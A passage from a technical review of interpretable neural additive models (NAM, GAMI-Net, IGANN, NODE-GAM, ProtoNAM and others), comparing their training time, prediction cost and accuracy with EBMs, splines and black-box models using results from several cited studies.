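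A "pass" probably means something different for an EBM, most likely one round in which every feature gets a new tree. Zhang and colleagues list about 10,000 stumps (trees with a single split) per feature. At one round per stump, training would take a little over eight minutes. This rough estimate doesn't support the idea that a few networks train faster than many trees.

Much of the NAM's slowness comes from its software. The five feature networks have about 32,000 parameters in total, so a pass over 10,000 rows takes around a billion multiplications. A modern GPU can do that in a small fraction of a second, so most of the 5.5 seconds must have gone on overheads, such as moving data and launching many small operations. Zhang and colleagues used the original NAM code, and a better implementation could probably close much of the gap.

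Training can take hours in larger applications. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) describes a neural additive model for retail sales that took between 5.4 and 8.4 hours to train on each of three datasets. Three classical forecasting methods were faster on a laptop. The quickest took at most ten minutes, and the other two took up to two and four hours. The temporal fusion transformer, a black-box neural network, was slower than the additive model, taking between 14 and 18 hours for the same task.

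Tree-based models can train quickly on large datasets. Hu and colleagues tested their own tree-based GA2M, GAMI-Lin-T, on datasets with 50 features and between 100,000 and 10 million rows. Fitting took from less than a minute to a few minutes. They had put considerable effort into optimising the code, so other tree packages may be slower.

### Sharing one network between all the features

The neural basis model, introduced in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022), replaces the separate feature networks with a single shared one:

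1. The shared network takes one number and returns 100 numbers. Each output, plotted against the input, is a basis function, a building block for curves.
2. Every feature's value goes through this same network.
3. Each feature has its own 100 weights, and its curve is the weighted sum of the basis functions.
4. The model adds up the curves as usual, and training adjusts the shared network and all the weights together.

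Like a spline model, the model gives the reader one curve per feature, but it learns the building blocks of each curve instead of starting with fixed ones.

The shared network has 62,820 parameters, and each additional feature adds only 101. For D features, the ratio of the NAM's size to the neural basis model's is

6,402 / (62,820/D + 101)

With 10 features the two models are the same size. With 100 features the NAM is almost nine times as large, and the ratio approaches 63 as the number of features grows. With around 100 features, the original NAM code reportedly took about 20 times as long to train, a larger gap than the difference in size.

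Sharing makes the model bigger when there are few features. On Zhang and colleagues' five-feature dataset, the neural basis model had about twice as many parameters as the NAM, yet each pass took 3.5 seconds, compared with 5.5 for the NAM. Running one medium-sized network can be faster than running several small ones, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of training time.

Running fewer networks also reduces computation. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) does this for datasets with many features by adding feature selection to both designs.

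### Fixing the hidden layer in advance

The Gaussian process NAM goes further and does not train a hidden layer at all. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points tend to have similar heights. Zhang and colleagues approximate it with a sum of waves:

f(x) = w1·φ1(x) + ... + w100·φ100(x), where φs(x) = √(2/100) · cos(zs·x/b + cs)

The procedure is short:

1. Choose 100 frequencies z from a normal distribution and 100 shifts c between 0 and 2π. These never change, and all the features share them.
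2. For every row, compute the height of each wave at the value of each feature.
3. Fit a penalised linear regression to these heights, or a logistic regression for a yes-or-no outcome. This sets the weights w, the only parameters the model learns.

The width b stretches or squeezes the waves, and a larger b makes the curve smoother. Each feature can have its own width. The algorithm takes these widths as inputs, so the analyst still has to choose them.

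The model learns 100 parameters per feature plus a constant, which makes 501 for the five-feature lending data, compared with about 32,000 for a NAM. Each pass took 50 milliseconds on a CPU, the same as an EBM. The regression problem is also convex, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum. Two runs with the same waves and widths give the same curves, so there is less reason to train an ensemble from different random starts.

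This saving comes from replacing the NAM's deep networks with sums of fixed waves with penalised weights. Splines work the same way, but use polynomial pieces instead of waves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is algorithmically a simple linear model. They did not expect it to be clearly more accurate than a NAM, but argue that a deep network has no obvious advantage when it only has to learn a curve over one feature. That seems right for most smooth curves, and it raises the question of why one would use deep networks.

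### Backfitting the networks

Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo reduce the number of passes instead. Their R package, neuralGAM, trains each network for one pass per round of backfitting, with at most ten rounds by default. For a yes-or-no outcome, it also recomputes its targets up to ten times, so each network gets at most 100 passes, compared with 1,000 in a NAM. However, the networks have to be trained one after another. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo do not report training times, so it is unclear how much faster the package is in practice.

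They do compare two ways of estimating uncertainty. One trains an ensemble of ten models. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, trains one model and computes its predictions 150 times with dropout left on. If training takes time T and computing the predictions once takes time P, the ensemble takes 10T + 10P and dropout takes T + 150P. With ten minutes of training and one second per set of predictions, the ensemble takes about 100 minutes and dropout 12.5. Dropout needs less computing time unless P is more than about a sixteenth of T. Training the ensemble's members in parallel can shorten the wait, but the total computation stays the same.

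### IGANN and the "interpretability tax"

The interpretable generalised additive neural network (IGANN), which Mathias Kraus and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines shallow networks with boosting:

1. Fit a linear model, so that every curve starts as a straight line.
2. Compute what the lines fail to explain.
3. Fit small, shallow networks to this remainder and add their output to the curves.
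4. Repeat, so that a curve bends only where the data call for it.

The best available timings suggest that the model is not quick to train, even though a feature with a straight-line effect needs hardly any correction and training never involves a deep network.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable models on 216 real datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Every job ran on a single CPU core without a GPU, with a limit of 300 seconds for the final fit. IGANN was the slowest of the models they timed on both numerical and yes-or-no outcomes, and slower than the EBM. They suspect its neural networks are the cause and expect a GPU would make it much faster. They note that Kraus and colleagues also found long running times for IGANN.

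Billa and colleagues conclude from these timings that there is an "interpretability tax". EBM, IGANN and a polynomial regression that drops unneeded terms took 10 to 100 times as much computation as simpler models. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as an ordinary decision tree.

The name is a little misleading because all the models in the comparison are interpretable, including the fast ones, such as linear regression and ordinary decision trees. The results therefore measure the extra training time needed for more flexible curves, or for a longer search for a simple model, rather than the extra time needed to train an interpretable model instead of a black box. They support the view that EBMs train faster than at least one neural GAM on an ordinary processor. The study didn't include NAM, ExNN, GAMI-Net or spline GAMs, so it doesn't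 show how those would rank.

### Producing the curves without training

GAMformer, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids training on the user's data altogether. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, describe it as the first GAM built on a foundation model, a large network trained in advance for use on many datasets. It works in three steps:

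1. The developers train a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to turn a table of examples into shape functions. They do this once.
2. A user gives the trained network a new table, including the known outcomes.
3. The network processes the table in a single forward pass and returns a curve for each feature. Its own weights do not change.

The user avoids the training passes, repeat runs and tuning that a NAM needs for each dataset. TabPFN, a black-box model that uses the same approach, gives an idea of how fast this can be. Miftachov and colleagues report that its first version learned from millions of synthetic datasets and can make predictions for tables of up to 1,000 rows in under a second.

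The initial training still takes compute, but it is done once for all later users. Table size is a more practical limit, because the network must process the whole table at once. Newer black-box models of this kind handle 50,000 or even 500,000 rows, so this limit may matter less over time.

### Predictions are cheap

A trained GAM can make predictions with very little computation, however long it took to train, because stored curves can replace the networks. With 1,000 points per curve, a model with 20 features needs 20,000 stored numbers, and each prediction takes 20 lookups, a sum and the link function. Running the networks would take about 128,000 multiplications per prediction.

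The software can compute values between the stored points by linear interpolation. This is exact for a ReLU network except where the curve has a kink between two points. An ExU network needs a finer grid around its steep jumps.

An ensemble that averages its members' sums on the log-odds scale takes no more space or computation to run than a single model, because it needs only one averaged curve per feature. GAMI-Net's heatmaps take more space, but 20 heatmaps of 100 by 100 points need only 200,000 numbers, which is small for a modern computer. ExNN must compute its weighted mixes before looking up the curves, but with 10 curves and 20 features that takes only 200 multiplications.

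A black-box network can't be replaced by a lookup table in this way, since a table covering 20 features at just ten values each would have 10^20 entries. Because additive models can be stored as tables, the choice between splines, trees and networks hardly affects how much computation their predictions take. The computation needed for training matters most to people who refit their models often, such as retailers forecasting demand. But they can start each update from the existing network, and *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* notes that this takes less time than the first training.

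## Are they more accurate than splines, boosted additive models and black boxes?

With careful tuning, neural additive models are about as accurate as EBMs and clearly more accurate than linear models. Black boxes such as boosted trees and deep networks usually do a little better, and sometimes much better when the outcome depends on strong interactions. With default settings, some neural additive models have done worse than predicting the average for every case.

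### The designers' own tests

Agarwal and colleagues compared NAMs with EBMs, two simple models and two black boxes on four datasets. The black boxes were a deep network that takes all the features as input together and XGBoost, a popular package for boosted trees that can split on any feature. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five test folds.

| Model | Intensive-care deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California house prices (RMSE) | FICO credit scores (RMSE) |
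|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 ± 0.007 | 0.975 ± 0.010 | 0.728 ± 0.015 | 4.344 ± 0.056 |
| Decision tree | 0.768 ± 0.008 | 0.956 ± 0.004 | 0.720 ± 0.006 | 4.900 ± 0.113 |
| NAM | 0.830 ± 0.008 | 0.980 ± 0.002 | 0.562 ± 0.007 | 3.490 ± 0.081 |
| EBM | 0.835 ± 0.007 | 0.976 ± 0.009 | 0.557 ± 0.009 | 3.512 ± 0.095 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 ± 0.006 | 0.981 ± 0.008 | 0.532 ± 0.014 | 3.345 ± 0.071 |
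| Deep network | 0.832 ± 0.009 | 0.978 ± 0.003 | 0.492 ± 0.009 | 3.324 ± 0.092 |

NAM and EBM each did better on two datasets, and the differences between them are no larger than the variation between folds. Some of that variation exists because certain folds are harder for every model, so comparing the models fold by fold might detect smaller differences. But these results give no reason to prefer either networks or trees for accuracy alone.

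How far the NAM trails the black boxes depends on the dataset. On house prices, the deep network's error was 12% lower than the NAM's, a difference several times the variation between folds. The NAM still achieved about 70% of the deep network's improvement over linear regression, compared with 84% on the FICO data. The gap is probably larger for house prices because they depend on location, which is set by latitude and longitude together. A latitude curve can't raise the predicted price in one city without raising it all the way across California at that latitude. On the intensive-care data, the NAM was within 0.002 of the deep network, but XGBoost was 0.014 ahead of the NAM.

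The NAM scores appear to come from ensembles. On the intensive-care data, averaging raised the AUC only from about 0.829 to 0.830, so a single NAM would have been nearly as good there.

Comparing the fraud AUCs with other papers' results is risky, because they look more like areas under the ROC curve, although Agarwal and colleagues call them precision-recall areas. Only about one transaction in 579 was fraudulent. If logistic regression's 0.975 is a ROC area, the average fraud ranked below 2.5% of the legitimate transactions, or about 7,100 of them over the whole dataset. If it is a precision-recall area, nearly every fraud ranked above nearly all of the 284,000 legitimate transactions, which is hard to believe of logistic regression.

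Yang and colleagues tested GAMI-Net more widely. Besides the bank and bike data, they used another 20 regression datasets, with 500 to 20,640 rows and 3 to 266 features. They concluded that GAMI-Net and the EBM have comparable accuracy, and that it is hard to predict which will do better on a given dataset. They expect GAMI-Net to do better when the true curves are smooth, and the EBM when they consist of steps.

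They also found GAMI-Net competitive with black boxes, but one of these, a neural network with two hidden layers of 40 and 20 units, was a weak baseline. With 20 features, it has 1,681 parameters, about a quarter of what GAMI-Net uses for a single curve. Matching it doesn't show that GAMI-Net can match deep networks in general. Their XGBoost models, with 500 trees and a tuned depth, were probably a harder test.

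### What happens without tuning?

Zschech and colleagues compared five additive models that they had not designed (splines, EBM, NAM, GAMI-Net and ExNN) with six common models on the same 12 datasets. They used five-fold cross-validation and kept each model at its default settings or those its designers recommended, except that they allowed the EBM ten interactions.

The results for the seven yes-or-no outcomes are F1-scores, which combine the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. A higher score is better. The table omits three of the six common models: a decision tree, a random forest and a second version of boosted trees.

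| Dataset (rows) | Splines | EBM | NAM | GAMI-Net | ExNN | Logistic | XGBoost | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water safety (3,276) | 0.557 | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.464 | 0.642 | 0.646 |
| Stroke (5,110) | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.930 | 0.928 |
| Customer churn (7,043) | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.799 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.782 | 0.790 |
| FICO repayment (10,459) | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.619 | 0.728 | 0.708 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.716 |
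| Adult income (32,561) | 0.854 | 0.866 | 0.727 | 0.856 | 0.851 | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.850 |
| Bank deposits (45,211) | 0.893 | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.898 |
| Airline satisfaction (103,904) | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.773 | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.958 |

For the five numerical outcomes they reported the RMSE.

| Dataset (rows) | Splines | EBM | NAM | GAMI-Net | ExNN | Linear | XGBoost | Network |
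|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices (205) | 0.132 | 0.083 | 1.112 | 1.001 | 0.129 | 0.090 | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| Student grades (649) | 0.732 | 0.730 | 1.239 | 1.000 | 1.390 | 0.731 | 0.800 | 0.781 |
| Violent crime (1,994) | 0.503 | 0.311 | 1.152 | 0.388 | 0.511 | 0.312 | 0.343 | 0.351 |
| Bike rentals (17,379) | 0.182 | 0.060 | 1.214 | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.499 | 0.041 | 0.079 |
| House prices (20,640) | 0.242 | 0.181 | 1.131 | 0.266 | 0.223 | 0.352 | 0.163 | 0.214 |

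The EBM was the most accurate interpretable model on six of the 12 datasets, including all five with numerical outcomes. A black box scored best on eight datasets and an additive model on five, counting a tie on the bank data for both. Zschech and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because the best black box never beat the best interpretable model by more than 0.012 in F1-score or 0.019 in RMSE. "No strict trade-off" seems fair, since the black boxes did not always win. But the 0.019 gap was on bike rentals, where the EBM's error was 46% higher than XGBoost's.

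On the stroke data, nine of the eleven models had an F1-score of 0.927 or 0.928, so the dataset hardly distinguishes them. Only about 5% of the patients had a stroke. If the F1-score is an average over both classes weighted by their size, a model that predicted "no stroke" for everyone would probably get the same score.

The neural models' results varied much more than the EBM's. NAM did worse than linear or logistic regression on ten of the 12 datasets. The numerical outcomes appear to be scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so predicting the average for every case would give an error of about 1. NAM's error was above 1 on all five datasets with numerical outcomes. GAMI-Net's error was 1.001 on car prices and 1.000 on student grades, the two smallest datasets, which suggests it learned almost nothing from them.

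GAMI-Net's recommended settings may explain this failure. They set aside 20% of the training rows for choosing when to stop training and which terms to keep, which is about 33 of the 205 cars under five-fold cross-validation. The learning rate is also very low, so training may have stopped before the curves had moved far from their starting point. Overall, GAMI-Net did better than splines on five datasets and worse on five, even though it can use pairs of features and a plain spline model cannot.

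Zschech and colleagues attribute NAM's results to strong overfitting and suspect that its default settings don't suit a wide range of datasets. Results on the California house price dataset, which Agarwal and colleagues also used, support this. Agarwal and colleagues' tuned NAM had an error 23% lower than linear regression, whereas Zschech and colleagues' untuned NAM had more than three times the error of linear regression. Agarwal and colleagues' tuned dropout rates ranged from 0 to 0.8, so a single default is unlikely to have worked everywhere.

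These results are a good guide to the accuracy an analyst would get from each package without tuning it, but not to how accurate the designs can be. Default settings probably favour mature software such as InterpretML, whose developers have had years to find defaults that work on most tabular datasets, whereas NAM's code came from a research project. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using an untuned NAM than against NAMs in general.

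### What the plots looked like

Zschech and colleagues also compared the models' graphs for the Adult data. In the spline's graph, the effect of age on income became positive at about 30, rose until about 50, dipped slightly until 70 and then rose again. The EBM and GAMI-Net curves had similar patterns. GAMI-Net's curve was smooth like the spline's, while the EBM's moved in steps, with finer detail and some sharp jumps. Zschech and colleagues considered such jumps useful when the data contain real thresholds, but hard to justify when noise or outliers might have caused them.

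The models' results were less similar for other features. The curves for capital gains had clearly different shapes, although the models' F1-scores differed by at most 0.012. Several features were almost equally important in the EBM's ranking, while a single feature dominated GAMI-Net's. Zschech and colleagues suggest that this feature may have absorbed some of the other features' effects.

The untuned NAM's curves were too jagged to produce comprehensible plots. Poor settings can therefore make a NAM harder to read as well as less accurate. The study judged GAMI-Net a good compromise, with smooth curves, few terms and strong predictions, and recommended both it and the EBM as first choices for predictive modelling. Its scores support the EBM more strongly than GAMI-Net, at least for numerical outcomes.

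### Comparisons with tuned models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), including several members of the same group, ran a larger follow-up study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven GAMs with seven other models on 20 datasets and tuned them extensively, using 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. They again concluded that tabular data involves no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, so the earlier conclusion did not depend on default settings.

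According to Billa and colleagues, this study puts the EBM and IGANN, the boosted neural GAM, on the frontier between performance and interpretability, meaning that no other GAM in the study was better on one without being worse on the other. The result for IGANN is not fully independent, because Kraus, Weinzierl and Zschech took part in the comparison and also helped design IGANN, which *Interpretable generalized additive neural networks* (Kraus, Tschernutter and colleagues, 2023) introduced.

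Billa and colleagues, who had no such connection to IGANN, tested interpretable models on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes. They gave each model up to 50 rounds of tuning per fold. They used nine models for numerical outcomes and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, which they count as 16 methods, but four models were in both groups, so there were 12 different models. IGANN was the only neural additive model among them.

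On numerical outcomes, the EBM had the best average rank, followed by a group containing IGANN, polynomial regression and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. The EBM's lead over IGANN was statistically significant, but its lead over symbolic regression was not in a comparison of scores instead of ranks. On yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did poorly, but the other models' scores overlapped too much to rank them.

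They also tested how well the models performed when the test cases differed from the training cases. For numerical outcomes, they left one quarter of the outcome range out of the training data and tested each model on that quarter. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest.

Kraus and colleagues had found that IGANN could beat the EBM, especially on datasets that were small or had few features. Billa and colleagues say the results differ because the earlier study allowed the EBM no interactions. If they are right, the EBM's lead may come largely from its interaction heatmaps and be only weak evidence on whether trees fit single-feature curves better than networks do. Billa and colleagues' limits on computing time may also have hurt IGANN, the slowest model they timed.

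### Do unrestricted neural networks beat GAMs?

If unrestricted networks regularly beat GAMs by a wide margin, restricting a network to one feature per curve would usually make it much less accurate. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two on a total of 430 datasets. The papers reported that the network was better on 27% of the datasets, the GAM was better on 19%, and the two were equivalent on 9%. The verdict on the rest was unclear, often because the paper was mainly about another model.

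Counting verdicts ignores the size of the differences, so Doohan and colleagues also analysed the scores. For RMSE, they took the logarithm of the GAM's error divided by the network's, which is zero when the errors are equal and about +0.10 when the GAM's error is 10% higher. They did the same with 1 − AUC and 1 − R², where R² is the share of variation the model explains. The log ratios centred on zero for all three measures and varied widely in both directions.

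GAMs had higher AUCs than networks on datasets of up to 350 rows in papers published until about 2017, and networks had slightly higher AUCs on datasets of 2,800 rows or more in papers published until about 2015. Neither difference was statistically significant in later papers. Better training methods may have helped networks on small datasets, but the papers rarely give enough detail to check.

After accounting for year, field, sample size and similar characteristics, Doohan and colleagues found that 76% to 97% of the remaining variation was between papers rather than between datasets in the same paper. Some of this could reflect the kinds of data each group used, but it also suggests that researchers' choices, such as how thoroughly they tuned each model, matter at least as much as the choice between a GAM and a network. The contrast between the tuned and untuned NAMs is an extreme example.

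The review provides little evidence about modern deep learning. The median dataset had 1,400 rows and seven features. Most papers did not report the size of their networks, and among those that did, the median was 21 parameters, excluding those in the input layer. Of the networks with a reported depth, 70% had a single hidden layer. Even if GAMs match small, shallow networks like these, they may not match the best black boxes.

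### What decides which model wins?

Hu and colleagues used simulations to compare XGBoost, the EBM, GAMI-Net and their own GAMI-Lin-T (also known as GAMI-Tree) and examine which conditions favour each. The study is therefore not independent of either GAMI model. Each simulated dataset had 30 features, ten of which affected the outcome. The table gives the mean squared error with 50,000 rows, half of them used for training. Random noise contributes 0.25 to the error.

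| True function | Correlation of features | XGBoost | GAMI-Lin-T | GAMI-Net | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: products of all 45 pairs | 0 | 0.528 | 0.307 | 0.297 | 0.320 |
| 1: products of all 45 pairs | 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.318 | 0.290 | 0.891 |
| 2: eight pairs of varied form | 0 | 0.396 | 0.269 | 0.266 | 0.293 |
| 2: eight pairs of varied form | 0.5 | 0.456 | 0.275 | 0.342 | 0.413 |
| 3: four pairs, two with waves | 0 | 0.441 | 0.278 | 0.431 | 0.321 |
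| 3: four pairs, two with waves | 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.286 | 0.460 | 0.505 |
| 4: pairs and two triples | 0 | 0.497 | 0.603 | 0.570 | 0.685 |
| 4: pairs and two triples | 0.5 | 0.603 | 0.372 | 0.350 | 0.953 |

In the first three functions, at most two features interact at a time, so a GA2M can represent them and XGBoost gains nothing from its ability to model interactions among three or more features. XGBoost has to learn from the data that the outcome is a sum of simple parts, whereas GA2Ms have that structure built in. When the structure is correct, building it in can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. On the first function with uncorrelated features, GAMI-Net had a lower error with 50,000 rows (0.297) than XGBoost had with 500,000 (0.349).

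The fourth function includes two three-way interactions, such as the product of three features, which curves and heatmaps can't fully represent. With uncorrelated features, increasing the dataset to 500,000 rows therefore reduced XGBoost's error from 0.497 to 0.337, but GAMI-Net's only from 0.570 to 0.553. By a rough calculation, the part of the three-way terms that a GA2M can't capture has a variance of about 0.3. Adding the noise gives a minimum error of about 0.55, so GAMI-Net was already close to its limit.

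With correlated features the order reversed, and GAMI-Net and GAMI-Lin-T beat XGBoost even on the fourth function. Hu and colleagues explain that correlation makes part of a three-way interaction look like a combination of simpler effects, which these models can fit. They expect XGBoost to win if the three-way interaction is large enough. Predicting the winner therefore requires knowing both whether a dataset contains complicated interactions and how much of their effect simpler terms can capture.

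Correlation hurt the EBM most. On the first function, its error rose from 0.320 to 0.891, and it was still 0.690 with 500,000 rows. The likely cause is that the EBM fitted its curves first and never corrected them after adding the heatmaps. GAMI-Net retrains everything together at the end, and GAMI-Lin-T returns to its curves several times. Trees are probably not the cause, because GAMI-Lin-T uses them too. The EBM's training has changed since 2023, so this weakness may now be smaller.

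The shape of the curves mattered less when there were more data. An EBM approximates a slope with a series of flat steps. Ten equal steps come within a twentieth of the line's total height at every point, and more steps come closer, but each step needs enough rows to estimate its level. On the second function with uncorrelated features, which is mostly smooth, the EBM's error was 0.293 and GAMI-Net's was 0.266 with 50,000 rows. With 500,000 rows, the errors were 0.261 and 0.257. Smoothness is therefore most useful in small and medium-sized datasets. It becomes a disadvantage when the true function has a sharp threshold, which a tree can match with a single split.

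Even simpler models do better on very small datasets, unless a neural model has strong, well-chosen regularisation. On the 205 car prices in Zschech and colleagues' study, only the EBM did better than linear regression, and all three neural additive models did worse than splines or about the same. Billa and colleagues found that the EBM and IGANN scored lower when there were many features relative to the number of rows, while linear models and symbolic regression were less affected. They also found that the choice of model made little difference when one feature was strongly correlated with the outcome.

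On real data with plenty of rows, the gap between splines and black boxes often depends on pairs of features. For bike rentals in Zschech and colleagues' study, the error was 0.182 for splines, 0.060 for an EBM with ten feature pairs and 0.041 for XGBoost. The EBM achieved 87% of XGBoost's improvement over splines on bike rentals and 77% on house prices. Some of the EBM's gain may come from its more flexible curves, but both datasets clearly contain interactions.

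The interpretable models lose less accuracy where interactions are weaker. On Hu and colleagues' million mortgage records, the AUC was 0.861 for XGBoost, 0.856 for GAMI-Lin-T, 0.853 for the EBM and 0.850 for GAMI-Net, each with a standard deviation of 0.003. They called these results comparable. XGBoost's lead of 0.011 over GAMI-Net is probably real, but many lenders would accept the lower accuracy for a model they can read. The simulations with yes-or-no outcomes also gave very similar AUCs for all the models, because a yes or no carries less information about the underlying function than a number does.

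### Black boxes in 2026

By 2026, pretrained models such as TabPFN have joined boosted trees and ordinary networks as serious black boxes for tabular data. A benchmark by the consultancy AIMultiple includes TabPFN-3.5, TabFM and LimiX-2, along with boosted trees. Pretrained models can be inexpensive to run. The whole benchmark cost about $0.68 in GPU time for TabPFN-3.5, but about $27 for TabFM.

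Newer networks that train on a single table are also more complex than the small ones in Doohan and colleagues' review. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, a paper on transformers for tabular data, states that additive models often have less predictive power than these networks.

The comparisons above don't show whether the gap between black boxes and additive models has grown, because Agarwal, Yang, Zschech, Hu and their colleagues tested no pretrained models, and Billa and colleagues tested no black boxes. Any claim that additive models match black boxes therefore needs a date and a list of the black boxes tested.

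The gap has probably grown most on small tables. A GAM does well there because its assumptions make up for a shortage of data, and pretraining can do the same without limiting the model to a sum of curves. On large tables where curves and a few heatmaps capture almost everything predictable, even a much better black box can gain little. An analyst can measure the gap on a particular dataset by comparing the errors of a pretrained model and the additive model on the same test cases.

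## Can later designs close the accuracy gap and stay readable?

Later neural designs come close to black-box accuracy on several standard datasets, mainly by letting features interact. Better single-feature curves have improved accuracy only slightly. The most accurate of these models are therefore harder to read than a plain NAM, and most of the evidence for them comes from their own designers.

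### How much is there to read?

A GAM with 20 features has 20 curves. Adding every pair brings 190 heatmaps, and adding every group of three features brings another 1,140 terms. A three-feature term doesn't fit on one heatmap, so an analyst would have to draw one for each of several values of the third feature. With ten values per term, that makes 11,400 heatmaps. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* gives this growth as the reason most designs stop at pairs. Some go further, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) deals with formal explanations for neural additive models of any order.

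Each feature also becomes harder to follow. With all pairs, age appears in 19 heatmaps as well as its own curve. Adding all triples puts it in another 171 terms. Selecting only some interactions can reduce this a lot. GAMI-Net, for example, keeps at most 20 pairs.

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang compared many designs, including two of their own, on the California house-price data in *ProtoNAM* (2024) and *Neural Additive Experts* (2026). The data have eight features and therefore 28 feature pairs.

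| Model | RMSE | What there is to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| NAM | 0.572 | 8 curves |
| EBM | 0.559 | 8 curves |
| NODE-GAM | 0.558 | 8 curves |
| ProtoNAM | 0.553 | 8 curves |
| NAM with pairs | 0.492 | 8 curves, 28 heatmaps |
| EBM with pairs | 0.492 | 8 curves, up to 28 heatmaps |
| NODE-GAM with pairs | 0.476 | 8 curves, up to 28 heatmaps |
| Neural additive experts | 0.451 | 8 bands and a gate |
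| XGBoost | 0.443 | black box |
| ProtoNAM with pairs | 0.438 | 28 heatmaps |

XGBoost's error is 0.129 lower than NAM's. ProtoNAM, which has the best single-feature curves in the table, closes about 15% of that gap, while adding feature pairs to NAM closes 62%. There is almost no gap on the Adult census data, where ProtoNAM and the EBM both have an AUC of 0.927 without pairs and XGBoost has 0.928.

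### Better single-feature curves

In *NODE-GAM*, Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) tried to combine the sharp jumps of decision trees with the training methods of neural networks. They started from NODE, a black-box network made of small decision trees. NODE softens its trees' decisions so that backpropagation can train them. A case can go partly down each branch, and a tree splits on a weighted average of the features. Trees in later layers also take the outputs of earlier trees as inputs.

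All of this mixes features together. Chang and colleagues separate them with three changes:

1. Over the first 4,000 training steps, they sharpen each tree's weights until one feature has a weight of 1 and the others have 0.
2. Every split in a tree uses that same feature.
3. A gate between two trees lets information through only if both trees use the same feature.

The model sets the gate by multiplying the two trees' weights feature by feature and adding the products. Early in training, one tree might have weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) on three features and another (0.5, 0, 0.5). The gate is then 0.25, and some information about the second feature leaks into a tree that also uses the third. Once the weights have become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the gate is 0 and the leak has stopped, so the finished model is a GAM.

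The version with pairs lets each tree use two features and connects only trees that use the same pair. Backpropagation chooses the pairs, so the model needs no separate ranking step such as FAST. After training, Chang and colleagues purify the heatmaps with Lengerich's method.

On eight datasets with up to 285,000 rows, the type of curve hardly affected accuracy: NODE-GAM, the EBM and splines scored similarly, with splines ranking best on average. On the bike rental data, the error was 100.7 for NODE-GAM, 100.0 for the EBM and 99.8 for splines. Adding pairwise interactions reduced it to 49.8 for NODE-GAM and 50.1 for the EBM, about the same as XGBoost's 49.2, though the unrestricted NODE reached 36.2.

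NODE-GAM did better on large datasets, but again mostly because of pairs. On five datasets with more than 500,000 rows, its error without pairs was on average only 0.5% lower than the EBM's. With pairs, it was 3.6% lower on average. The largest reduction was 7.3%, on the physics dataset Higgs, where NODE-GAM misclassified 25.7% of cases and the EBM 27.7%. The unrestricted NODE misclassified 21.0%, so NODE-GAM closed about 30% of the gap between the EBM and NODE.

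These gains may have required many more heatmaps. Chang and colleagues mention 67 interactions in a bike model with 11 features and 154 in an intensive-care model with 17. Eleven features have only 55 pairs, but adding the 11 curves and the constant gives 67, and the same sum for 17 features gives 154. The models therefore seem to have contained every possible pair. Higgs has 28 features and 378 pairs, while Chang and colleagues appear to have limited the EBM to 64 pairs on the large datasets. Part of NODE-GAM's lead there could come from the extra terms.

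NODE-GAM can also learn from unlabelled data, which helps when labels are scarce. Chang and colleagues first trained it on unlabelled rows, hiding 15% of the values and having the model reconstruct them. They then replaced the final weights and trained on the labelled rows, using between 0.5% and 10% of the labels. Pretraining improved the AUC on six of seven datasets, by up to 6%. The pretrained model also beat the EBM on three of six datasets, by up to 10%. A hospital with many records but few confirmed diagnoses could benefit from pretraining without making the model harder to read, because it adds nothing for a reader to inspect.

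Sharper curves can also be useful when they don't improve accuracy. In the intensive-care data, NODE-GAM and the EBM both showed a sudden drop in risk where a measure of blood oxygenation was 332, but the spline missed the drop. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, and Chang and colleagues had replaced the missing values with the average, 332. An analyst who sees the drop can therefore spot this quirk in the data.

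ProtoNAM approaches the smoothness of neural curves differently. For each feature it learns a set of representative values, called prototypes, each with its own straight line. An input x first passes through a weighted average of these lines, where the weight of the prototype at μ is proportional to

exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

The width σ shrinks from about 1 towards 0 during training. With prototypes at 0 and 1 and an input of 0.3, the nearer prototype has 55% of the weight when σ = 1 and more than 99% when σ = 0.2. By the end of training, each input uses only its nearest prototype's line, so the result can jump at the midpoint between two prototypes.

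ProtoNAM then passes this value through several network layers and adds up their outputs to form the curve. Training penalises the error of the first layer alone, of the first two together, and so on. This pushes the first layer to learn the main shape and later layers to correct it, much like boosting. On house-price data, removing this layered training raised the error from 0.553 to 0.568, whereas removing the prototypes raised it only to 0.555. Most of the gain therefore came from the layered training.

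The prototypes did change the curves. ProtoNAM's longitude curve dips sharply at 117.7°W, where NAM's hardly dips. Xiong and colleagues attribute the dip to Laguna Woods Village, a large retirement community whose age rules limit the number of buyers. This explanation is plausible, but the curve applies to every Californian home at that longitude, so other places may have contributed.

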